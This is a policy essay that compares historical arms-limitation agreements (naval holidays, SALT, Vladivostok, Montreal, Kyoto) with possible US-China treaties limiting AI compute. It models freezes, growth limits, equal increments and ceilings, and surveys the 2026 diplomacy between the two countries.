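Germany had fewer battleships than Britain, but a Navy Law set out in advance how many it would have and when it would replace them. In *England and the German Fleet*, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz (1920) recalled that a 1908 amendment made the fleet much stronger without adding any ships. It brought forward the replacement of old ships, and the new ones were dreadnoughts, a type of battleship that had shaken confidence in everything built before. The scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online traces the naval race to this amendment and to the British "Navy Scare" of 1909. A freeze on the number of chips would likewise let a country grow stronger by replacing old chips with more powerful ones.

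Britain worried about a sudden German build-up as well as Germany's published schedule. According to a German account cited by the historian Woodward, the Admiralty reckoned that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by February 1912 if it built at its normal rate. But Germany could build faster without warning if it stockpiled materials and the arms maker Krupp worked at full pressure. Britain's program for 1909–10 included eight battleships.

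Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who became German chancellor in July 1909, offered to start building fewer ships a year for a time but keep the planned size of the German fleet. In return, Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral in a continental war.

The British government objected to both parts. A country that takes six years instead of three to build 12 battleships still ends up with 12, so the government wanted Germany to stop enlarging its navy as well as slow down. A promise of neutrality would also have endangered Britain's friendships with France and Russia. The Kaiser and Tirpitz opposed concessions, and German negotiators pointed out that British policy might change after Germany had given up the security of its Navy Law.

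The British objection to a mere delay is weaker for AI. Britain wanted fewer German ships, so a delay alone did little for it. People who want to slow AI mostly want time to make models safe, so a limit that only postponed the same amount of compute could still give them much of what they want. The German worry applies more directly, because a trailing power that slows down has to trust the leader's later behavior.

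Negotiators also disagreed about which ships to count. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history blog, Tirpitz offered in 1911 to accept a British advantage of 15 to 10 in large warships, provided that Britain's total included the *Australia*, the *New Zealand* and any other ships the empire paid for. Britain wanted about 16 to 10, only one more ship for every ten German ones. But if Germany had ten ships and Britain left the *Australia* and the *New Zealand* out of its total of 16, Britain would actually have 18. Negotiators of a compute treaty would likewise have to decide whether to count machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

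### Churchill's naval holiday

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany both skip a year of naval building. Bethmann Hollweg told the German parliament in April 1913 that experts saw obstacles but that Germany would wait for concrete proposals, according to a cable in *Britain and Germany* (Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive). Churchill made one that October, when Britain planned to start four large ships the following year and Germany two. He offered to postpone Britain's ships if Germany postponed its own, The Spectator (1913) reported.

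If Britain had 16 ships and Germany had 10, the ratio Churchill was aiming for, building as planned would have brought them to 20 and 12, or 1.67 to 1. A holiday would have kept the ratio at 1.6, slightly favoring Germany, because Britain planned to grow by the larger percentage. However, Churchill's four planned ships did not include any that Canada might pay for, or British substitutes for them. If Britain had started three of those extra ships during the holiday, as many as Canada's government had proposed, the ratio would have risen to 1.9.

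German newspapers saw little reason to accept Churchill's proposed naval holiday, a pause in building battleships. According to December 1913 reports in Papers Past, one paper wrote that Germany could afford its battleships and would pay double if necessary. The conservative *Kreuzzeitung* believed that Churchill wanted the holiday because Britain could not keep pace with Germany's normal program, and it called his appeals interference in German sovereignty. A trailing power that thinks it is about to catch up sees a pause as a trick to stop it.

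Churchill had little support at home either. The opposition called his plan unworkable, and foreign policy officials were against arms talks with Germany, according to the International Churchill Society (2015). Britain and Germany were at war within a year of his last offer.

A one-year pause would matter far more for chips than it would have for battleships. On recent trends, it would keep the ratio between the leader and the trailing power at 9 instead of letting it rise to nearly 16. That would suit a trailing power with weak factories, as long as the leader did not exempt some of its own chips.

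The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 paused the construction of new battleships for ten years, but it also held Japan to three fifths of the tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

### SALT I's unequal freeze

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, part of SALT I, on May 26, 1972. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and launch tubes on submarines) for five years while they negotiated a more complete agreement. Either side could add submarine tubes, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers.

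The table compares the 1972 figures in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) with the declarations both governments made in June 1979, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces.

| Launchers | US, 1972 | US, 1979 | USSR, 1972 | USSR, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,618 | 1,398 |
| On submarines | 656 | 656 | 740 | 950 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,358 | 2,348 |

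The figure of 1,618 is an American estimate, and some historians give 1,607. The Soviet Union exchanged old silos for submarine tubes until it reached its limit of 950. The United States never used its right to do the same, which shows that countries do not always build up to the maximum a treaty permits.

The Soviet Union had more launchers but fewer warheads. The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and send each to a different target. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a White House letter from June 1972 that put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. The freeze also left out bombers, and at the end of the decade the United States had more than three times as many as the Soviet Union.

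The United States gave up little in the freeze because it was not building launchers anyway. Its totals had not changed since 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding some 200 land-based missiles a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have added about 1,000 more in five years. Like the United States with launchers in 1972, China has a smaller stock of compute than a rival that is adding much faster, so a freeze would mostly stop the rival's growth.

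This argument is hard to make in public. Marshall Wright, a State Department official, warned before the signing that only the most sophisticated 5 percent of Americans would accept it. He predicted that the rest would ask why the United States had no building program of its own.

The rules for the baseline helped the side that had been building most recently. The agreement counted launchers under construction and let their owners finish them. It barred new silos only from July 1, five weeks after the signing, though both sides informally agreed to observe its limits immediately. A compute treaty would have to settle whether to include half-built data centers and chips on order in the baseline, and including them would favor the leader.

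The Soviet Union also wanted compensation for British and French submarines. In a unilateral statement, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), it accepted up to 50 missile submarines for the United States and its NATO allies combined. It claimed the right to build more of its own if the allies expanded their submarine fleets. The United States rejected this. China could make a similar claim about data centers in countries allied with the United States, and the United States would probably reject that too.

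### Multiple warheads and the Jackson amendment

Gerard Smith, who ran the American arms control agency, argued in 1969 for a ban on MIRVs. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". This happened under the Interim Agreement, which did not limit warheads and let both countries modernize their missiles as long as they did not make a silo more than 10 to 15 percent larger.

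Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, later complained that the Americans had used spare room in their silos to replace a 35-ton missile with one of 120 tons, though his figures changed as he spoke. He did not call it a violation, because the rules allowed modernization. Under a freeze on the number of chips, owners could likewise defend replacing old chips as modernization.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. Senator Henry Jackson argued that "You cannot freeze technology" and that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty (Congressional Record, 1972). His amendment to the resolution approving the agreement became law in September 1972. It asked the president to seek a later treaty that did not hold the United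 States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

The United States deployed its first land-based MIRVs in 1970, four or five years before the Soviet Union, which followed in 1974 by Kieninger's account or in 1975 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Origin of MIRV*. Kieninger calls the American decision to rely on MIRVs self-defeating. The agreed data for November 1978 partly support this, since the Soviet Union had 576 land-based launchers with multiple warheads to America's 550, but the United States still led on submarines by 496 to 128.

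Jackson was right that a lead in technology fades faster than a lead in numbers fixed by treaty. This is a reason for a compute treaty to count performance from the start, so that neither side has to bet on how long its rival will take to match its chips.

### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

In November 1974, Brezhnev met Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, near Vladivostok to agree on the outline of a replacement treaty. The Soviet Union had earlier suggested a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side by 1985, with an interim limit of 2,200 for the United States to offset its allies' submarines. *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, a briefing paper Sonnenfeldt sent to Ford, noted that the interim limit would have virtually no effect on American weapons programs. The difficulty was "the appearance of inequality". One American counterproposal favored the United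 States in MIRVs, allowing it 1,320 and the Soviet Union 1,120 until 1984.

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brezhnev asked Kissinger what he thought of a deal with unequal numbers of both launchers and MIRVs for the whole period. Kissinger replied that he would personally prefer it on strategic grounds, since with equal totals the last 200 American systems would be old and not very good. But he and Ford thought Congress and the public would reject unequal numbers. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko objected that his side would face questions too, about American bases in Europe and British and French nuclear weapons.

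Brezhnev then proposed the same limits for both countries: 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union gave up its demand for compensation for allied forces, and the United States got numerical equality, which its secretary of state considered militarily unimportant. A government could similarly refuse to sign an unequal compute limit that both sides find acceptable in private, because of how the numbers would look at home.

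The equal limit on MIRVs favored the Soviet Union, which had barely begun to deploy them. Kissinger told Brezhnev that the Soviet Union "will be able to catch up". By June 1979 it had 752 launchers with multiple warheads and the United States had 1,046. If the Soviet Union started deploying them at the end of 1974, it had added about 170 a year and would have reached the limit in late 1982 at that rate. But it added only 48 in the seven and a half months before the June 1979 count, and at that rate it would have reached the limit in late 1986.

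The ceiling of 1,320 left room for the weaker side to catch up, but it did little to make that happen. The United States was also well below the ceiling, and it added no launchers with multiple warheads between November 1978 and June 1979, apparently by choice. The leader in compute has shown no sign of slowing down by choice, so an equal ceiling would have to be close to the leader's current stock to have the same effect as that restraint.

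At a news conference printed in the Department of State Bulletin's *President Ford's Visit to Japan, the Republic of Korea* (1974), Ford promised to stay below the ceiling of 2,400 but also said the United States had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling". Growth limits would create the same incentive to fill an allowance. In 1979 the United States was below the ceiling, with 2,283 missiles and bombers, while the Soviet Union had 2,504 and would have had to cut. The two governments signed a full treaty, SALT II, that June. The Senate never ratified it, but both sides largely observed its limits until 1986, when President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be guided by them.

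### The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 5 of the original text let a developing country postpone the required cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year. During those ten years, its use could grow as long as it stayed under that level.

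This works like an exemption for small stocks, except that the threshold depends on population. At 0.3 kilograms per person, the threshold for China's population of about 1.1 billion was 330,000 tonnes a year, roughly what the whole United States had used in 1986. The threshold per person was about a quarter of American use per person, but China had more than four times as many people.

A similar rule for compute would be extremely generous to China. If a country were exempt until it had a quarter as much compute per person as the United States has now, China could build slightly more than 9 units before any limit applied, about as much as an equal ceiling at the leader's present stock would allow. For a country the size of Portugal, the same threshold would be about 0.07 units.

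After the delay, each developing country had to make its cuts from a baseline, the lower of 0.3 kilograms per person and its own average use from 1995 to 1997. A baseline set years in the future gives countries an incentive to use more before then. China's average for those years was under 60,000 tonnes, less than a fifth of what the 0.3-kilogram threshold allowed, so the incentive evidently had only a limited effect. Substitutes were becoming available, and factories that made CFCs had no long-term future.

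The exemption alone did not persuade the largest developing countries to join. China and India held out until the members agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund that would help pay for the switch to other chemicals. The members also tightened the timetable several times. The final version required industrial countries to give up CFCs by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010, 14 years longer.

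Staggered dates also led to smuggling. In the 1990s, developing countries could still legally make CFCs, and smugglers brought them into the United States and Europe. Chips would tend to move toward any country with a looser limit. They would be legal there, but the problem would be false declarations about where they ended up.

Developing countries wanted refrigerators, and the Montreal Protocol's fund helped them make refrigerators without CFCs. Access to the leading country's AI models could do something similar for businesses in a country that agreed to hold fewer chips. The analogy is weakest for military uses, where access would be a poor substitute for chips because the leading country could cut it off.

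### Europe's shares of the Kyoto target

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the fifteen countries then in the European Union had to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 8 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. They divided the target among themselves. Portugal could emit 27 percent more than in 1990, Greece 25 percent more and Spain 15 percent more, while Germany had to cut by 21 percent.

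These are different percentages for different parties, counted from a fixed and backdated baseline. Germany had emitted about 20 times as much as Portugal in 1990. If both used their full allowance, the ratio would fall to

20 × 0.79 / 1.27 ≈ 12.

Applying the German and Portuguese percentages once to compute would cut the leader from 9 units to 7.1 and raise the trailing power from 1 to 1.27, for a ratio of 5.6. The leader would have to scrap a fifth of its chips, which no growth limit requires. The change in Europe was also very gradual, averaging growth of 1.2 percent a year for Portugal and a decline of 1.2 percent a year for Germany over the 20 years from 1990 to the middle of the target period.

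The result was close to what the members intended. Together they beat the 8 percent target, helped by the recession after 2008, and Portugal and Greece stayed within their limits. Spain exceeded its limit and bought emission credits abroad. Trading works for a gas that does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but trading compute allowances would let the leading power buy the trailing power's unused allowance and widen the gap that the allowance was meant to close.

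Germany could accept a large cut partly because the backdated baseline let it count the reductions from the closure of much of East Germany's heavy industry after reunification in 1990. The United States has no similar reductions to count, because its compute has grown every year. European Union members also shared a budget through which the richer ones already subsidized the poorer, and Germany had no reason to fear Portugal burning more oil.

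Emissions are a flow, so Portugal can emit more one year, emit less the next and be back where it was, but chips stay in service for years. Giving a trailing power a larger share of new chips would narrow the gap much more slowly than the yearly figures suggest, because the leader would still have all the chips it installed earlier.

### Counting silos and counting chips

Compute changes much faster than anything these agreements covered. The United States had the same number of missile silos in 1979 as in 1972. At 2.6-fold a year, a country's compute would grow about 120-fold over the five years SALT I was meant to last. Negotiators took two and a half years to reach SALT I, long enough for compute to grow 11-fold at that rate. The parties to a compute treaty would need a formula for updating the baseline, or an early standstill, because any number they discussed at the start would be out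 of date by the signing.

Warships and silos were also easy to see, since a dreadnought took years to build and satellites could photograph a silo. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) notes that the parties to SALT relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. They agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the agreement covered. Data centers are just as easy to see, but their contents are hidden. Brezhnev described a similar problem to his aides at Vladivostok, telling them that they could see American silos and missiles but not how many warheads a missile carried.

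Kissinger's solution was to count any missile with multiple warheads as one missile, whether it had 3 warheads or 23. Inspectors could similarly assume that every data center holds the most powerful chips its electricity supply could run, unless the owner proves otherwise. This would spare them some inspections but overstate the capacity of a country with less efficient chips, so most Chinese sites would have to admit inspectors to be counted accurately.

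Dreadnoughts reduced the value of Britain's many older battleships, which gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms. Faster chips also reduce the value of the United States' older chips, but American companies design most of the best new ones, so each generation tends to renew the American lead.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Compute is very valuable to the companies that own it, and a government limiting it would be asking them to give up sales and its own military to accept restraint. Lamberth and Scharre also find that agreements are easier to reach when they need fewer countries, as when the Cold War superpowers could settle a limit between themselves. Compute has some of that advantage, because the United States and China together hold more than four fifths of the world's total.

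## Which limits could a leader and a trailing power both accept?

The most promising compromise would let both countries add the same amount of compute each year until they reached a common ceiling. The leader would keep its full absolute lead for several years, while the trailing power would become relatively stronger from the start and eventually catch up. However, American companies would have to give up most of their growth, and the published results of the US-China talks on AI include no limit on compute. In the examples below, the leader again starts with 9 units and the trailing power with 1.

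### What a lead in compute is worth

How a government judges a limit depends partly on how it thinks compute turns into power. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and Rent-Seeking Success Functions* (1989), distinguished contests that turn on the ratio of the two sides' resources from contests that turn on the difference. In a ratio contest, a trailing power with T units that faces a leader with L units has a chance of winning, or a share of the prize, of

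p = T^m / (T^m + L^m),

where m measures how strongly an advantage in resources counts. If m is 1, a country with 1 unit against 9 gets 10 percent, and so does a country with 10 units against 90. Companies that use AI systems to compete for the same customers might be in a contest like this.

In a difference contest, the chance is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (L − T))),

where k measures how much each extra unit counts. Suppose that each AI system defending a network can stop one attacker. Nine attackers against one defender leave 8 free to do damage, but 90 against 10 leave 80, although the ratio is the same.

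If k is 0.275, both formulas initially give the trailing power a 10 percent chance of winning. Under a 50 percent annual growth limit, its chance stays at 10 percent in the ratio contest. In the difference contest, it falls to 3.6 percent after one year and 0.7 percent after two, because the leader's advantage grows from 8 units to 12 and then 18. A percentage limit therefore preserves the trailing power's position only if ratios, rather than differences, determine the outcome.

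Equal increments, by contrast, help the trailing power more than the leader in the ratio contest. A second unit would raise the trailing power's chance of winning from 10 to 18 percent, while a tenth unit would raise the leader's only from 90 to 91 percent. In the difference contest, the two additions cancel out.

Research is probably closer to a ratio contest. In the formula Tadepalli uses, having nine times a rival's research compute gives the same speed advantage whether the totals are large or small. Military uses may be closer to a difference contest, if the outcome depends on how many systems a country has left after countering its rival's.

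A third view is that what matters is whether a country passes a threshold, such as having enough compute in one laboratory to keep up. CSIS takes this view and compares compute with nuclear weapons, of which a country needs enough to deter its rival but not as many as its rival has. It expects the Chinese government to concentrate chips for this purpose, partly through a national network that pools computing power much as a grid pools electricity.

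Suppose the threshold is 3 million H100-equivalents, in line with the millions of chips per model that CSIS expects by 2030. If China can give one laboratory half of its national stock, it would need a stock of 3.3 units to reach that threshold. The table compares the three views. It assumes that the trailing power uses its full allowance, except under a ceiling, where its stock grows 50 percent a year. For the gross limit, it also assumes that a fifth of each stock retires each year.

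| Rule | Stocks after five years | Trailing power's chance, ratio contest | Trailing power's chance, difference contest | Years to reach 3.3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 9 and 1 | 10% | 10% | never |
| 50% growth limit | 68.3 and 7.6 | 10% | almost 0 | 3 |
| Net increment of 1 unit | 14 and 6 | 30% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Gross additions of 1.8 units | 9 and 6.4 | 41% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Equal ceiling of 9 units | 9 and 7.6 | 46% | 40% | 3 |
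| Equal ceiling of 18 units | 18 and 7.6 | 30% | 5% | 3 |

On the threshold view, a 50 percent growth limit is as good for China as an equal ceiling, and only the freeze keeps China below the threshold. But if the threshold rises in proportion to the leader's stock, China never reaches it under a percentage limit. The threshold of 3.3 units is 37 percent of the leader's initial stock, and a percentage limit keeps China at 11 percent of the leader's stock indefinitely.

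Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took little compute to train, so the threshold for training may also be much lower than CSIS expected. If runs of that size are enough, China has already crossed the threshold, and only compute for research and for running models remains in dispute.

### Why China might refuse, or agree

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual agreement. The most obvious target is China's supply of compute.

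How much leverage that provides depends on which supply Washington threatens. Cutting off Nvidia's H200s might not achieve much. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rented compute provides more leverage, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent more than a third of the compute they use. Washington already restricts these rentals under its rule of November 2026 and did not ask for a limit in return, but it could still offer to relax the rule as part of a deal.

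Plan A argues that China would want an agreement too. In its scenario, the United States has a significant lead in both models and compute by 2029, and falling behind becomes more frightening as AI becomes more powerful. A side that expects to lose is better off with an enforced tie. Recent trends in chips support this. If the leader's stock grew 2.6-fold a year without an agreement and the trailing power added half its starting stock each year, the ratio between them would rise from 9 to 30 in two years. Even a freeze would be better for China, because it would hold the ratio at 9.

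But China may not expect to fall behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates that American models lead China's by about eight months and says it is unclear whether the gap will grow. China already leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and older kinds of semiconductors. Even if a few years of AI progress could erase those leads, China's leaders might doubt it. They would then see little reason to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

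One Plan A author replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but America would have more, since the side falling behind generally has more reason to want one. This is true, but it also means that one side tends to lose interest as the other gains it. Both would be most willing to make a deal while neither was sure who would be ahead in ten years.

The numbers give a rough idea of how confident China would have to be to refuse. A net increment limit of one unit a year would bring the ratio down to 2.3 in five years. If the leader grew 2.6-fold a year without an agreement, China could match that result only by growing

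2.6 × (9 / 2.33)^(1/5) ≈ 3.4

times a year. The older IDC forecast had China growing by only 39 percent a year. However, if Beijing expected American growth to slow to 50 percent a year without a treaty, China would only have to double its compute annually. Beijing's expectations about the American investment boom may therefore matter as much as its expectations about its own factories.

### Whether the United States can afford a limit

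Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because it leads by several years in compute, though only by a few months in research. He means that labs would run research below full speed, for instance by capping the compute they use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. This might reduce overall speed only slightly, because a steadier pace might avoid setbacks like the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Labs would also gain time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise erase any lead overnight.

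Parrack suggests that the United States use twice as much compute for research as China does and put the rest into safety and security. This works only while the United States has far more compute in total. Suppose China uses half of its compute for research, and the United States has R times as much compute as China. For every unit of compute China owns, the United States then uses one unit for research and has R − 1 left, while China has 0.5 left. The United States has more left than China only if R is above 1.5.

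The table shows how long that would last. In the first column, China uses its full allowance or, under a ceiling, expands its compute by 50 percent a year.

| Rule | Ratio falls to 1.5, full allowance | Ratio falls to 1.5, China adds half a unit a year |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze or equal percentage limit | never | never |
| Net increment of 1 unit | after 15 years | never |
| Equal ceiling of 18 units | after 6.1 years | after 22 years |
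| Equal ceiling of 9 units | after 4.4 years | after 10 years |
| Gross additions of 1.8 units | after 4.4 years | never |

Parrack's premise holds indefinitely under the rules that China likes least, but it also holds for a long time under equal net increments. Under the low ceiling or the gross limit, it would fail before the mid-2030s if Chinese chipmaking grew rapidly.

National totals overstate the American lead over China, because several competing companies own the American compute. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States cannot. If China gave most of its compute to one laboratory, that laboratory could do more research than the national ratio suggests.

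In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that any terms could satisfy both the American and Chinese governments. Plan A appeals to China because it offers access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These are the concessions the United States would be most likely to reject. If a deal preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment. Better verification would not help, because it can detect violations but does not give a country a reason to comply.

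Friedman also thinks that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker system under their own control. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security. An American president would face different obstacles, since companies own the data centers, Congress controls spending, and the Senate must approve treaties.

This objection is strong against Plan A, which requires a great deal at once, but weaker against a limit on chips alone. Such a limit need not involve giving China any algorithms, and it can let China catch up slowly enough that the United States keeps a large lead for years. Friedman himself thinks narrower measures could be worthwhile, including conditional relief from export controls.

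Plan A would let each country disable the other's new data centers, which could be harder to accept than the numerical limits on compute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if China's economy depended less on GPUs than America's, Beijing might gain by disabling both countries' data centers. An equal power to disable compute would then favor the country with less of it, which would give Washington a reason to prefer limits that rely on inspections.

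### What Washington and Beijing have said

Beijing rejected Amodei's September essay within two days. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The essay was easy for the ministry to attack because, besides asking the industry to slow down, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of foreign data centers.

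Three Chinese researchers developed the criticism in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei accepted that Chinese cooperation would eventually be needed while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes strategic infrastructure rather than an ordinary business.

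These are objections to a slowdown combined with chip restrictions. In Stan's account, none of the three addressed a cap that would bind both countries. An equal ceiling would address Xiang's complaint, at least in principle, but a percentage limit that left export controls in place would confirm it.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position could change as its companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Leicht points out that American companies have not yet agreed on what pacing means. They could measure it by what models can do, by how much compute goes into research or by how they divide resources between old and new models. Governments can hardly negotiate a limit before someone settles the definition.

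Official talks have covered other subjects. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI. In September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but the discussions left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The dialogue's first session took place as part of the countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

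Before the September summit in Washington, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

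In November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI. He also told CNBC that American labs had to keep their technological lead, which he considered the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before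 the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on chips and remote access. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Some advocates of US-China talks on AI want to keep limits out of them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue for a modest exchange between technical experts that leaves out export controls and any trade of chips for Chinese restraint. The previous attempt, in Geneva in 2024, went badly partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials. Chris McGuire, a former American official, is more ambitious. He thinks one goal should be an agreement that constrains China's AI development and places modest constraints on American capabilities, though he would also keep export controls out of the talks.

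Experts may well learn to trust each other sooner if nobody is bargaining. But a limit on national compute could not be discussed without bargaining, because export controls help determine how much China can build. The trade consultations are therefore a more natural place to discuss a limit than a meeting of model testers.

### Which rule suits which side

The table gives each country's likely view, inferred from the effects of each rule and the positions above. Neither government has commented on these rules.

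| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | keeps the ratio at 9, but stops all growth | tolerable for a few years while its factories are weak |
| Fixed ratio of one ninth | very favorable | unacceptable, because it writes second place into the treaty |
| Equal percentage limit | favorable | unfavorable, especially if unused growth lapses |
| Net increment of 1 unit | keeps an 8-unit lead but gives up most growth | favorable, but never brings parity |
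| Gross additions of 1.8 units | unfavorable, because its lead wears out | favorable, even with weak factories |
| Equal ceiling of 9 units | acceptable only if it expects Chinese chipmaking to stall | very favorable if it expects rapid growth |
| Equal ceiling of 18 units | easier to accept | less favorable, because the gap widens first |
| Cap per training run | keeps its chips, but loses its advantage in large runs | equal largest runs, but far fewer chips to run models |

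The two countries' preferences overlap most on a limit that lets each add the same net amount of compute every year. For example, the United States might start with 9 units and China with 1, and each might add one unit a year. After five years, the United States could tell its public that it still led by 8 units, and China could tell its own that the ratio had fallen from 9 to 2.3. Both would also have the same allowance, which matters in domestic politics, as Ford and Kissinger found with missile limits.

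On its own, however, this limit would keep China in second place forever, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse that. Adding a common ceiling would let China catch up. If both countries could add one unit a year up to a ceiling of 14, the United States would reach the ceiling after five years and China after thirteen. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall to 1.5 after a little over eight years, so if the limit started in 2027, the American advantage that Parrack relies on would last until about 2035.

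Chinese officials might answer that parity in thirteen years is worth little if AI transforms the world in five. They could ask for a ceiling of 11 units, which would bring parity after ten years, or ask that both countries count replacements toward the limit. The Americans would presumably want a higher ceiling, but both sides would be bargaining over one number, which is easier than arguing about whether China should ever be allowed to catch up.

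China would also have to import about half of its allowance, or some 900,000 H200s, because it can make only about half a unit a year. CNAS calculated that the American export rule of January 2026 might allow nearly that many, about 850,000. The United States could therefore offer the chips as part of the bargain, and Nvidia would gain the sales. But Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so Beijing might not concede much in return.

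The main obstacle to an agreement is the cost to American companies. At the recent pace, the United States would add about 14 units in the first year, so a limit of one unit would remove 93 percent of the new chips. China would give up nothing at first, because its factories cannot make enough chips to reach even that limit. A limit of 4.5 units would reduce the loss to American companies, but if China's output stayed at its current level, the United States would still have nine times as much compute after five years. A president who wants to preserve American leadership is unlikely to accept the tighter limit unless he comes to fear AI itself more than China's progress.

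The two governments might also accept a low equal ceiling because they disagree about how fast China's compute will grow. Bessent thinks that China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right and China adds only half a unit a year, it would need 16 years to reach a ceiling of 9 units. If Beijing expects its stock to grow by 50 percent a year, it would count on parity in 5.4 years. Each could sign believing that the other had misjudged Chinese chipmaking. Such a deal would be fragile, because within a few years production figures would show that one of them was wrong.

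A cap on training runs might suit both countries if China cares most about thresholds and the United States cares most about deployment, but it is the hardest rule to verify.

A short freeze could come before any of these. China would probably lose ground from 2027 to 2030 without an agreement, so it would give up at most about 1.5 units of its own production in return for a complete halt to American growth. China would need a written commitment to the next stage, with dates, because if ending the freeze required both sides to agree, the United States could keep China in second place indefinitely by refusing.

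Washington could also start without China. MacCarthy and Schonander favor parallel steps, which each country takes for its own reasons without making them conditional on the other's. Parrack's argument suits that approach. In Dean and Larsen's example, American companies use 66 percent of their compute for capabilities research, which would be about 6 of the country's 9 units. They could cut that to 1 unit and still do twice as much research as China would if it used half of its single unit. Competing companies would not make such a cut voluntarily, so the government would have to divide the allowance among them.

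Smaller steps would fit the talks already under way. Friedman suggests that the two countries notify each other of certain activities and give each other managed access to declared civilian clusters. Every rule that starts from a baseline would need such declarations, and the countries could make them before saying which rule they prefer. Declaring clusters as of a past date would avoid setting off a rush to build.
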